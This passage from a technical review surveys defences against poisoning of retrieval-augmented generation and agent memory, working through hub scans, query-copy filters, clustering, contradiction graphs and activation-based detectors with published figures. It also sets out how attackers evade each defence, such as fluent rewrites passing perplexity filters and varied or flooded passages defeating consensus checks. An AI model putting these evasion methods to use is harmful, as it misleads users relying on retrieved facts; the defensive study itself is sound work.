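The constant makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the rates follow a bell curve. Suppose the median in the 1,000-record memory is 2% and the MAD is 0.5%.

| Record | Hub rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| Hub that matches many topics | 20% | 24.3 |
| Typical record | 2% | 0 |
| False claim aimed at one question | 0.5% | −2.0 |
| Record whose trigger nobody has used | 0% | −2.7 |

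Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats, so the hub in the table stands out clearly, but the aimed claim and the trigger record score below a typical record. Using the median also makes hubs stand out more. If ten of the 1,000 records were hubs like this one and the rest followed a bell curve, an ordinary z-score would give each hub only about 9, whereas the median-based version would give about 24.

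A high count may only mean that a record covers a popular subject, so the software also measures how widely the hits are spread. It sorts the queries into $n$ clusters, finds the share $p_j$ of an item's hits that came from each cluster, and computes the normalised entropy:

$$s=\frac{-\sum_j p_j\log p_j}{\log n}$$

The result is 1 if the hits are spread evenly over all clusters and 0 if they all come from one. With four clusters, an item that gets 90% of its hits from one and 10% from another scores 0.23. In the tests, universal hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at a single topic scored 0.06.

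A third measure is stability. The software makes small random changes to the queries and checks whether the 200 most suspicious items keep their hits. An item that keeps them is probably central in the embedding space and gets a higher score. Under 4% of hits changed for hubs made by Zhang and colleagues' method, but up to 68% changed for hubs made by averaging document embeddings. Habler and colleagues conclude that the stability measure catches the averaged hubs, but the score rises with stability, so it should rank those hubs lower.

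Finally, the software adds the measures together, with weights of 1.0 for the z-score, 0.3 for spread, 0.2 for stability, and 0.5 each for the scores for hubs within one topic and for items that match queries in another medium, such as images. It also checks for near-duplicates, in case an attacker plants several copies. By default, the software labels the top 1% of items as high risk. It would therefore label about 10 records in a memory of 1,000 even if none were poisoned, so the label is more useful for choosing which records to review than for detecting whether an attack has occurred.

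### Universal hubs and topic hubs

Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two image collections and five in a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items. They set an alert budget, the share of the collection that a person is willing to review. At a budget of 0.2%, or 10 items, the scan found 9 of the 10 hubs in each image collection. At 0.4%, it flagged all 10 hubs along with 10 harmless images. In the financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five hubs.

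On one image collection, the z-score alone found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding the spread measure raised this to 100%. The full system found 90%, but there were only ten hubs, so it missed just one.

Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. The researchers planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless universal hubs and allowed ten alerts. The global scan found none of the topic hubs because all ten alerts went to harmless hubs. Its AUROC was 0.995 because the topic hubs still outranked nearly everything else in the collection. When the researchers repeated the scan using only queries from the targeted topic, it found all ten.

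A defender who doesn't know which topic an attacker has chosen has to scan every topic. One of the image collections has 101 topics, so ten alerts per topic could mean 1,010 alerts for 5,010 images. The defender also can't catch a passage aimed at one question by narrowing the scan to that question. If every query is a version of the playlists question, the true record and the false one both have a hub rate near 100%.

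To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages with nothing planted in them. The 99.9th percentile score was 5.0 and no passage they reviewed reached 10, whereas planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have raised no false alarms if the scores are comparable, but they may not be. If the scan again used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, it could have retrieved at most 200,000 of the million passages. The median and the MAD would then both be zero, and the z-score formula would divide by zero, so the software must have calculated these scores some other way.

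The z-score also detects hubs less reliably as they become more common, because they shift the median. Its AUROC was 1.00 in all five collections tested when planted items made up 2% or less. At 10%, it fell to 0.87 for medical abstracts and 0.76 for computer code. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the scan.

### What makes an aimed passage retrievable

A hub scan ranks an aimed passage below ordinary records, so a defender needs to know what else distinguishes it. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured which part of a planted document gets it retrieved. For each of 623 queries from two standard test collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, they added five documents that repeated the query, either alone or followed by an injected instruction.

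With BGE-small, a compact embedding model, the copied query alone put a planted document in the top ten every time. Adding the instruction left this rate at 100% on SciFact and lowered it to 98.8% on NFCorpus. The copied query accounted for nearly all of the retrieval success, so a detector at this stage can gain more by looking for copied queries than by looking for harmful content.

An attacker doesn't need to know the whole query. Sung and colleagues also tested a search that combined keywords with an older type of embedding, using 162 of the longer SciFact queries. With two randomly chosen words from a query, about a fifth of its searchable words, a planted document reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%.

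One defence is to reject documents that repeat too much of the query. The researchers scored each document by the share of the query's words it contained, giving rarer words more weight, and rejected those scoring 0.95 or higher. This blocked every document that copied a full query. They measured the effect on retrieval quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. On SciFact without any poisoned documents, the filter lowered nDCG only from 0.465 to 0.440, but on NFCorpus nDCG fell from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries have only about 2.5 searchable words on average, so a relevant document can easily contain all of them. A threshold of 0.40 also stopped most documents that copied just four words, but it reduced nDCG to below 0.1 on both collections.

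The playlists question has the same problem as the NFCorpus queries. Without its common words, it is little more than "playlists" and "Spotify". The true record contains both, so the filter would throw it out along with the wrong one.

### Splitting and masking documents

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, designed two methods that weaken the attacker's added words instead of rejecting the whole document.

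RAGPart relies on the fact that part of a document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. The system cuts each document into $N$ fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every combination of $k$ fragments. It then searches once with each set of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often. With $N = 5$ and $k = 3$, there are 10 combinations. If the attacker's words occupy two of the five fragments, nine combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. If a single poisoned fragment is too diluted to change the average much, as Pathmanathan and colleagues assume in their analysis, the attacker can influence only three of the ten searches, which is too few for the poisoned document to be kept.

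When a query arrives, RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few words at a time in each, and recalculates the similarity to the query. If hiding some words lowers the similarity by more than a set margin, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again. If an attacker pasted the question into an irrelevant document, deleting the question leaves little for the query to match.

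RAGPart and RAGMask were tested against irrelevant documents modified to match particular questions. On Natural Questions, with the Contriever retriever, pasting the question into these documents got at least one of them retrieved for 78% of questions. RAGPart reduced this to 3% and RAGMask to 4%. Both defenses also made the retriever miss some relevant documents. Without an attack, it found at least one relevant document for 78% of questions with no defense, 54% with RAGPart and 69% with RAGMask.

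The margin controls this trade-off in RAGMask. In a test on financial questions, an attack that blended the question into the document through a fluent rewrite succeeded 95% of the time without a defence. A margin of 0.01 reduced that to 7% but lowered the success rate for genuine documents from 74% to 66%. With a margin of 0.05, the rate for genuine documents was 73%, but 28% of attacks succeeded.

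Every document in these tests was irrelevant before the attacker changed it, which is the easy case for a defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a passage like "The capital of France is Berlin", because it is on the right subject without any added words. If RAGMask deleted the copied question from one of Zou and colleagues' poisoned texts, it would leave a false passage that is still on the right subject, and their false passages were often retrieved even without the question.

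### Distance from clean documents

A document that copies the question can also stand out from the genuine answers in embedding space. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked medical question answering in 225 combinations of collection, retriever, query and planted information. The poisoned documents stayed very close to the query, while genuine documents were less similar to it, even when the retriever returned them. As a result, the poisoned embeddings tended to be nearly at right angles to the genuine ones.

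Their detector measures an embedding's distance from clean documents in a way that reflects how the clean documents are distributed. The defender first chooses which queries to protect and collects clean documents for them. The 2024 preprint of the paper gives the Mahalanobis distance as an example. It counts a shift for more in directions where the clean documents vary little:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{\big(u_j\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}}$$

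Here $\mu$ is the average of the clean embeddings, the $u_j$ are directions at right angles to each other, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the clean embeddings along direction $j$. Suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.1 gives an unremarkable distance of 0.5 in the first direction but a distance of 10 in the second.

Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection in almost all their tests, but their poisoned documents carried planted information, such as personal details, that is unlike a genuine medical answer. A false answer written in the style of the true ones should lie much closer to them. The method also needs plenty of clean text. If embeddings have 384 numbers and there are fewer than 384 clean documents, some directions have no measured variance, so the defender has to simplify the calculation. Few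 personal memories hold 384 records about one question.

This kind of measure may work better on records tied to a trigger, because they lie apart from ordinary memories. Wang and colleagues did not test such a measure against their attack.

### Query patterns and keyword search

Instead of measuring where a document lies, a defender can record which queries retrieve it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, calls this measure the query pattern differential:

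$$\text{QPD}(d)=\frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+f_{\text{benign}}(d)}$$

The two terms are how often sensitive queries and harmless queries each retrieve document $d$. A sensitive query is one an attacker might target, such as a question about bypassing a login. A document that only sensitive queries retrieve scores 1.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this measure caught 66.7% of poisoned documents in a Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% in a collection from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Both figures are consistent with just six poisoned documents per collection. The security site is probably harder because many of its genuine documents are about logins and attacks, so they also match mainly sensitive queries. The defender also has to list the sensitive queries in advance, and would probably not think to include one about playlists.

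Thornton's main recommendation is to change the search so that it combines vector similarity with BM25, a keyword score that rewards exact word matches. The combined score is $\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)\hat b$, where $\hat v$ and $\hat b$ are the vector and keyword scores, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The attack used pairs of planted documents that had to be retrieved together, and it counted as a full success only if they also stayed out of the results for most harmless queries.

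| Attack tuned for | Search method | Both documents retrieved | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Vector only | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Vector and keywords | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Vector and keywords | 100% | 20–44% |

Adding keyword search to vector search stopped the original attack completely, because the attack's text matched the query's embedding but not its exact words. Thornton describes the attack tuned for both embeddings and keywords as a partial success and compares its 20–44% with the original 38%. These figures measure different things, but on either measure the new attack did better against the combined search than the original did against vector search alone. The new attack competed against a sample of only 2,000 documents instead of 67,941, which made its task easier, so the result doesn't show that adding keywords makes a system less safe.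 But it gives little reason to expect much protection against an attacker who knows about the keywords. Thornton recommends setting α to 0.5 or lower, but a lower α gives keywords more weight, which helped this attacker. The success rate was 20% at α = 0.7 and 44% at α = 0.3.

The simplest attack is to copy the question into the planted document, which needs no tuning because the copy matches both the question's embedding and its keywords. In Sung and colleagues' test of a search that combined the two, one planted document per query reached the top ten for every SciFact query.

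### Garbled and fluent text

Some attacks replace words one after another to bring a text's embedding closer to a query, and the result often reads as nonsense. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, so it can detect this. For a text of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Ordinary prose has a much lower perplexity than a string of unrelated words.

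Pathmanathan and colleagues used GPT-2, a small early language model, to measure perplexity on Natural Questions. Clean documents scored 143. Documents with words optimised to match the retriever Contriever scored 989, and those optimised for another retriever, ANCE, scored 5,726. But documents with the question pasted in scored 119 and fluent rewrites scored 74, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would reject the clean documents before either of these.

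*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) presents a fluent attack of this sort and compares it with four others. The attack's documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and adding keyword search lowered this only to 79.2%. The table below shows the share of poisoned documents the detector flagged for three of the four other attacks. Zhong and colleagues' attack has no fluency constraint, while GASLITE limits how odd the text can become.

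| Detector | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard, a trained detector | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

Every detector did worst on the fluent text from SilentRetrieval. Perplexity flagged 8.7% of it, which is close to useless because Qian's threshold, set just above the 95th percentile for genuine passages, would also flag nearly 5% of those. The trained detector and the Mahalanobis distance look better, but the comparison gives no false-positive rates for them, and a detection rate of 34.2% could be useful or worthless depending on how much genuine text they flag. Human readers did not do much better. They flagged 14.7% of the fluent poisoned documents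 and 7.3% of the genuine ones, and with 150 of each, the difference could be due to chance.

Qian's PoisonedRAG texts had an average perplexity of 413, so they were probably made with the version of the attack that changes the question's words to fit the retriever. That would explain the 78.6% for PoisonedRAG, which seems to conflict with the finding that a pasted question does not raise perplexity. Copying a threshold from a paper is also risky. Qian and Pathmanathan and colleagues both used GPT-2 on text from Natural Questions, but clean passages scored 28 in Qian's experiment and 143 in the other. Qian's threshold of 50 would have rejected a typical clean document in the other experiment.

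Perplexity filters have had mixed results against trigger phrases as well. Wang and colleagues applied one to each memory before the agent stored it. With a threshold of 100, the attack from *AgentPoison* never succeeded, but their own attack succeeded 66% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 75 cut this to 40%. It also discarded so many genuine memories that the agent's accuracy on ordinary queries was 71%, compared with 86% at a threshold of 200. Rewording every memory and query with another language model also stopped the AgentPoison attack, but Wang and colleagues' attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. Its trigger looks like a name, and models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

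## Comparing retrieved passages with one another

A search usually returns several passages, and a defender can compare them before the model answers. Comparison can reveal signs of manipulation that no single passage shows, such as five passages that make the same claim in similar words, or one that contradicts the rest. Such comparisons work only if the retrieved passages include some honest evidence that either outnumbers the false evidence or looks different from it.

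### Removing tight clusters

Attackers often have a language model write several versions of one false passage. The versions share a claim and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings tend to lie closer together than those of genuine passages. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern in the first of its two stages. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts each passage in the group with the nearest average embedding and recalculates the averages until the groups stop changing. It discards the tighter group only if the passages in it also share much of their wording, since a group that shares little may be one false passage mixed with genuine ones. In the second stage, the language model writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and answers from whichever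 source it rates as more reliable.

K-means with two groups always produces two, even when nobody has attacked. The method that Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, propose can also find no cluster at all. It has four steps:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of the usual five. If two have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, drop the lower-ranked one.
2. Measure the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances and find the largest gap between consecutive ones. The midpoint of that gap is the threshold, $\tau$. If it is above about 0.70, a limit based on typical distances between honest passages, form no clusters.
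3. Start with every passage alone and keep merging the two closest groups until the closest ones left are further apart than $\tau$.
4. Score every cluster of at least three passages and delete the one with the highest score.

For a query $q$ and a cluster of $n$ passages with average embedding $\mu$, the score is

$$S=\frac{\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(n+1)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the average distance of the passages from $\mu$. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) A cluster scores high if it is relevant, large and compact, and a group of good sources can be all of these.

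One of Jiao and colleagues' examples asks what the football statistics organisation IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is the world's best goalkeeper. Five of the ten retrieved passages are rewordings of a false claim that he was voted the best defender, one gives the true answer, and four don't answer the question. These are the distances to the nearest neighbour:

| Passages | Distance to nearest neighbour |
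|---|---|
| Five false | 0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362 |
| Five others | 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951 |

A distance of 0.319 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, so the false passages are very similar but not similar enough to trigger the duplicate filter. The largest gap is between 0.362 and 0.611, so $\tau$ is about 0.486. The five false passages merge into one cluster, and the others stay unmerged. GuardRAG deletes the cluster, and the model gives the right answer.

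If the attacker had planted only one of the five, and ordinary passages filled the other four places, the false passage would have no close neighbours. The distances might then be 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.61, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95. The largest gap is the last one, and its midpoint, 0.875, is above the limit. GuardRAG therefore forms no clusters and passes all ten passages to the model, including the false one.

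Swapping the answers in the original ten passages produces a false alarm. Five news sites have each rewritten an IFFHS press release that says "goalkeeper", and the only other passage with an answer says "defender". Changing one word should barely move the embeddings, so the distances stay about the same. GuardRAG deletes the five accurate reports and leaves the false passage as the only one that answers the question. If the sites had copied the press release word for word, the duplicate filter would have reduced the copies to one, leaving no cluster to delete.

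TrustRAG's clustering stage also misses lone false passages. Zhou and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and five retrieved passages per question. On three datasets, clustering alone held the attack's success rate to 2–6% when two of the five passages were false, but the rate was 47–50% when only one was. The second stage reduced this to 9–18%, but it did so by drawing on the model's own knowledge.

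### Mapping contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) treats agreement as support for a claim. The model first answers the question from each passage separately. A natural-language inference (NLI) model, which labels two texts as agreeing, conflicting or neutral, then compares every pair of answers (45 pairs for ten passages). The system builds a graph that links two passages if the probability that their answers conflict is at least 0.5. It looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, uses search rank to choose among competing sets, and generates the final answer from that set.

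In the original Schmeichel example, each of the five "defender" answers conflicts with the one "goalkeeper" answer. If the four uninformative passages conflict with nothing, the largest set without a contradiction contains nine of the ten passages and leaves out the true one. The graph and the clusters give opposite results both here and for the press release.

| Passages that answer the question | GuardRAG | Contradiction graph |
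|---|---|---|
| Five reworded false, one true | Deletes the false ones | Drops the true one |
| One false, one true | Deletes nothing | Keeps the higher-ranked one |
| Five reworded true, one false | Deletes the true ones | Drops the false one |

Choosing between retrieved passages by rank makes sense in web search if established sites tend to rank higher. It gives less protection in a vector store, where an attacker can often get a passage to the top by copying the question into it.

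Jiao and colleagues tested both methods on ten retrieved passages, using questions from HotpotQA and GPT-4o as the answering model. When the number of false passages rose from three to five, the attack's success rate rose from 16% to 46% against ReliabilityRAG and from 6% to 8% against GuardRAG. This fits the example, since more copies of a claim help the attacker when the defense uses a graph but make a cluster easier to find.

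The graph also depends on the NLI model. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used model gave unrelated texts a contradiction score of about 0.99, nearly the same as real contradictions. Comparing short answers to one question, as ReliabilityRAG does, probably avoids some of these errors, but a passage about another subject could still produce false lines in the graph.

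### Attackers who vary their passages

GuardRAG worked well against attackers who did not account for it. Jiao and colleagues planted five false passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, using text that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG. The answering model in the last two rows is Llama 2 13B.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages deleted | 100% | 100% | 95% |
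| Other passages deleted | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Attack success without a defence | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Attack success with GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |

Across this attack and two others, all the retrieved false passages fell into a single cluster for 862 of 900 questions.

An attacker who knows this can try to break up the cluster. In one test, Jiao and colleagues split the five false passages into groups of three and two with different content. GuardRAG still cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 6% and deleted 99% of them. But it deletes only one cluster per question, so if the two groups had been far apart, it could hardly have deleted more than three of the five passages. The groups must usually have merged, so the test doesn't show how GuardRAG would handle separate groups. A group of two would be too small for it to delete.

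A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages per question and used feedback from the defence to choose the five that clustered least while still ranking high. GuardRAG then deleted 72% of the false passages. The model answered 64% of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

Attackers can also vary the method from passage to passage. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) created each false passage with one of three methods, chosen at random. One was PoisonedRAG, another altered sentences to raise a passage's rank, and the third added fake endorsements and recent dates to make a passage look authoritative. All five passages for a question supported the same false answer. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

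| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Altered sentences | Fake authority | Mixture of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 2% | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Without a defence, the mixture was less effective than PoisonedRAG alone, so its passages were not more persuasive on average. It did better against TrustRAG, probably because passages made in different ways are less alike and so harder for K-means to group together. Many of the false passages were fairly similar to the honest ones, so a rule that deletes unusual passages would miss them too.

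These results need some caution. The test used only 100 questions. In the mixed-attack results for two other answering models, Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o, every figure for one false passage per question matches one that Zhou and colleagues published for PoisonedRAG alone, and the results of the full TrustRAG system appear under ShieldRAG's name. The figures for Llama do not show this overlap.

ShieldRAG relies less on the first set of passages. It removes those that share too few or too many words with the question, gets a candidate answer from each of the rest, and searches again for evidence on each candidate, excluding the passages that produced the candidates. The model then extracts what seems well supported and combines it with its own knowledge. This takes about nine model calls per question and nearly five times as long as ordinary retrieval. With five mixed passages per question, the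 second search still returned poisoned text for 58% of the Natural Questions examples. In a separate test on HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the word filter and rewrote the passages to pass it raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 27%.

Honest passages can be similar enough that a defense deletes them. Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, similar to rewritten press releases, to a clean collection. GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies didn't cause this harm because the duplicate filter caught most of them.

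### Edits that leave nothing to compare

Giri and colleagues built an evaluation agent that combines several checks into a trust score:

$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

$F$ measures how well the passages support the model's answer, and $C$ measures how well they agree with each other. $P$ is an estimated probability of poisoning, based on suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within and between passages, and distance from the other passages. The agent distrusts an answer if $T$ is below 0.5. Since $P$ can lower $T$ by at most 0.25, the agent also multiplies $T$ by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as $P$ rises from 0.7 to 1. For example, if $T = 0.59$ and $P = 0.9$, the factor is 0.73 and the final score is 0.43.

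Each test had 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones, drawn from a set of questions that people often get wrong. The F1 score in the table combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Change to the document | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction to override the original | 15 of 15 | 1 of 85 | 96.8% |
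| Added a contradicting statement | 8 of 15 | 1 of 85 | 66.7% |
| Added misleading qualifiers | 3 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 33.3% |
| Replaced a name or number | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 0% |

The 96.8% is therefore a result for prompt injection. Much of the agent's success comes from its rules for override phrases. It missed every replaced name or number, the purest form of poisoning without instructions in the test.

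Part of the reason is that the edited document replaced the original, leaving no unaltered version in the collection, and the other documents mostly dealt with different questions. Giri and colleagues also tried a collection of 40 rules for writing secure software, where one rule often bears on another. There the agent caught 7 of 12 replacements, because some of the new values conflicted with other rules, but it also flagged 17 of 68 clean samples. On a dataset of fact-checking claims, its verdicts were right 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for labelling every sample clean.

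### Comparing what records lead an agent to do

An agent's memory often holds experience records, which describe how it handled earlier tasks and guide it on similar ones. A harmful record can look reasonable. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, which becomes dangerous when the email is a phishing attempt.

One system compares the reasoning that retrieved records lead to. It retrieves several records, four by default, and has the model explain how each one applies to the current task. It reduces each explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them, such as "email – looks urgent – open first". If one chain differs too much from the others, the system sets that record aside and saves the chain as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the system looks for lessons similar to the agent's plan and makes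 the agent revise the plan if it finds any.

Wei, Yang and colleagues state that this approach assumes only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. If so, retrieving more records should make the consensus more reliable, and their results support this. Against an agent that works with health records, the attack from *AgentPoison* succeeded 42% of the time with two retrieved records, 36% with four and 4% with eight.

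According to its abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, but cuts that large occur mainly at the retrieval stage. On the health-record agent, the success rate at that stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that changed the final result fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. On a question-answering agent, between 18% and 43% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 28% to 54% without the defence.

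Later tests were less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official checker on hospital data. It flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that the search returned, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) found that the result depends on the model doing the checking. A-MemGuard stopped half the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Terra, but under a fifth of those that had worked on the older GPT-4o mini. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the method fails once an attacker floods the store with consistent forged records, because these become the consensus. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same objection to anomaly checks in general.

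Isolated facts are harder for this approach to check. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that the relations in reasoning from malicious and benign records overlapped by less than 1% on average, so the chains had different shapes. But a false fact can produce a chain with the same shape as a true one. For example, "user – has – 15 playlists" and "user – has – 20 playlists" have the same shape and lead to the same kind of answer. The checker can detect that the numbers differ, but it can only count the records on each side to decide which is wrong. The user's other memories, such as the one about chamomile tea, produce no chain about playlists. If the search returns a single record, there is no consensus to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check in that case and does not treat the record as safe.

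### Public facts and private ones

When a test asks about public facts, the model may answer correctly without any honest evidence because it learned the answer in training. In one of Jiao and colleagues' tests, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five false passages gave Montgomery and four honest ones gave Lehigh. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster because they were so similar, then deleted them, leaving a page of apartment listings. The model still answered Lehigh, so the defence counted as a success under the usual measure of accuracy.

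TrustRAG's results show the same effect on a larger scale. When all five retrieved passages were false and written to support a wrong answer, the full system still answered 83% of the Natural Questions examples correctly. Most of those correct answers must have come from Llama's training. Wei, Hu and colleagues measured the contribution of such knowledge directly by removing the step in which ShieldRAG's model writes down what it knows. With five mixed passages, accuracy fell from 77% to 68%, and the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 14%.

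A model has no such knowledge of a user's playlists. If a search returned Karunanidhi's three false exchanges and the one true record, a contradiction graph would keep the false exchanges and drop the true record. GuardRAG might delete the three false exchanges if they are close enough together, since its minimum cluster size is three.

But if the total had really changed and the user had mentioned it in three later sessions, GuardRAG might delete three correct records. To tell the two cases apart, the system would need data on who wrote each record and when.

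## Measuring how one passage sways the model

Comparing passages shows which ones agree, but not which one the model used. Other detectors measure how the model responds to the passages, usually by recording numbers it computes while it reads and answers. These detectors can often find the passage behind an answer, but they have more trouble telling whether that passage is false, because a true passage that answers the question affects the model in much the same way.

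### Masking one word

A simple way to measure a word's influence is to hide it and see how the answer changes. Suppose a search for the playlists question returns three records, and the model gives the answer "15" a probability of 0.70. A program replaces "15" with a blank in one record at a time and checks the probability again. With invented figures, the result might be:

| Record | Probability of "15" before | After masking | Drop |
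|---|---|---|---|
| User has 15 playlists on Spotify (false) | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| User has read 15 books this year | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| User has 20 playlists on Spotify (true) | 0.70 | Nothing to mask | – |

The answer came from the number in the false record, and the same number in the record about books had almost no effect.

Copies make a single passage's influence harder to measure. If the model reads all three of Karunanidhi's false exchanges, masking one might lower the probability of the false answer only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the other two still supply it. The program would have to mask all three together to find the cause.

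The method also singles out true records. Without the false record, the model might answer "20" with a probability of 0.97, and masking "20" in the true record might lower this to 0.05. That drop of 0.92 is larger than the drop of 0.66 for the false record, because no other record contradicted the true one. A program that deleted the most influential record would then delete the only one that answers the question.

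### Learning from labelled attacks

One way around this is to train a detector on examples of both kinds, as *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) does. Its training data contains runs in which the model retrieved accurate text and answered correctly, and runs in which it retrieved poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer. For each run, *RevPRAG* records every layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes from the layer before) at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. A neural network learns from these activations to place runs of the same class close together and runs of different classes far apart. The detector then gives a new run the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

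Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. The false-positive rate was highest on HotpotQA, where it ranged from 1.6% to 7.0%, so the abstract's figure of "close to 1%" is a little low. RevPRAG performed as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was false.

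RevPRAG did much worse in a later test. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, replaced two of five retrieved passages with false ones and found that RevPRAG's AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75 on three datasets, including HotpotQA. Their test included attacks that failed to change the answer, whereas RevPRAG's poisoned class contains only successful ones, which may explain part of the gap. RevPRAG has no class for ordinary mistakes. If a model repeats an error from an outdated page, the detector can only label the answer correct or poisoned, and Tan and colleagues do not report which label such answers get.

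Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) describe another detector, CEG-RAG, in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*. It takes its activations from a reranker, a small model that many systems use to re-sort search results. A reranker reads the query and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. CEG-RAG uses the list of numbers that summarises each query-passage pair in the reranker's last layer. The training labels show only whether a set of retrieved passages contains poison. The detector learns which passages account for the label by comparing many sets, a technique called multiple-instance learning.

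CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG* project page describes tests on the same three datasets. The researchers sampled 4,000 questions from each and planted five false passages for 2,000 of them.

| | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sets detected | 98.3% | 95.1% | 85.0% |
| Poisoned passages detected | 97.6% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Attack success after repair | 11.2% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
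| Correct answers after repair | 50.0% | 41.1% | 14.0% |

The abstract calls the false-positive rate "very low" but gives no number. The repair step replaces suspicious passages with lower-ranked ones from the same search, then gives the top three to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On HotpotQA, about 70% of the answers after repair were neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted. Removing the false passages did not bring back the evidence the model needed.

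CEG-RAG recognises passages that resemble earlier attacks, whatever their effect on the answer, and does not examine the answering model. RevPRAG may partly do the same, because the model activations it uses also reflect the wording of the prompt. Both use texts made with PoisonedRAG, where a copy of the question inside a false passage could be enough to identify it.

### Comparing an output with clean runs

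A detector that needs no labelled attacks could, in principle, find kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tested this in a small study. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Levi had Llama 3.1 8B summarise up to ten different sets of five clean passages. The next runs replaced one or more of the clean passages with false ones from PoisonedRAG, until more than half were false. Levi recorded three things for each summary:

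- the activations in the model's last layer
- an embedding of the summary, made with a separate small model
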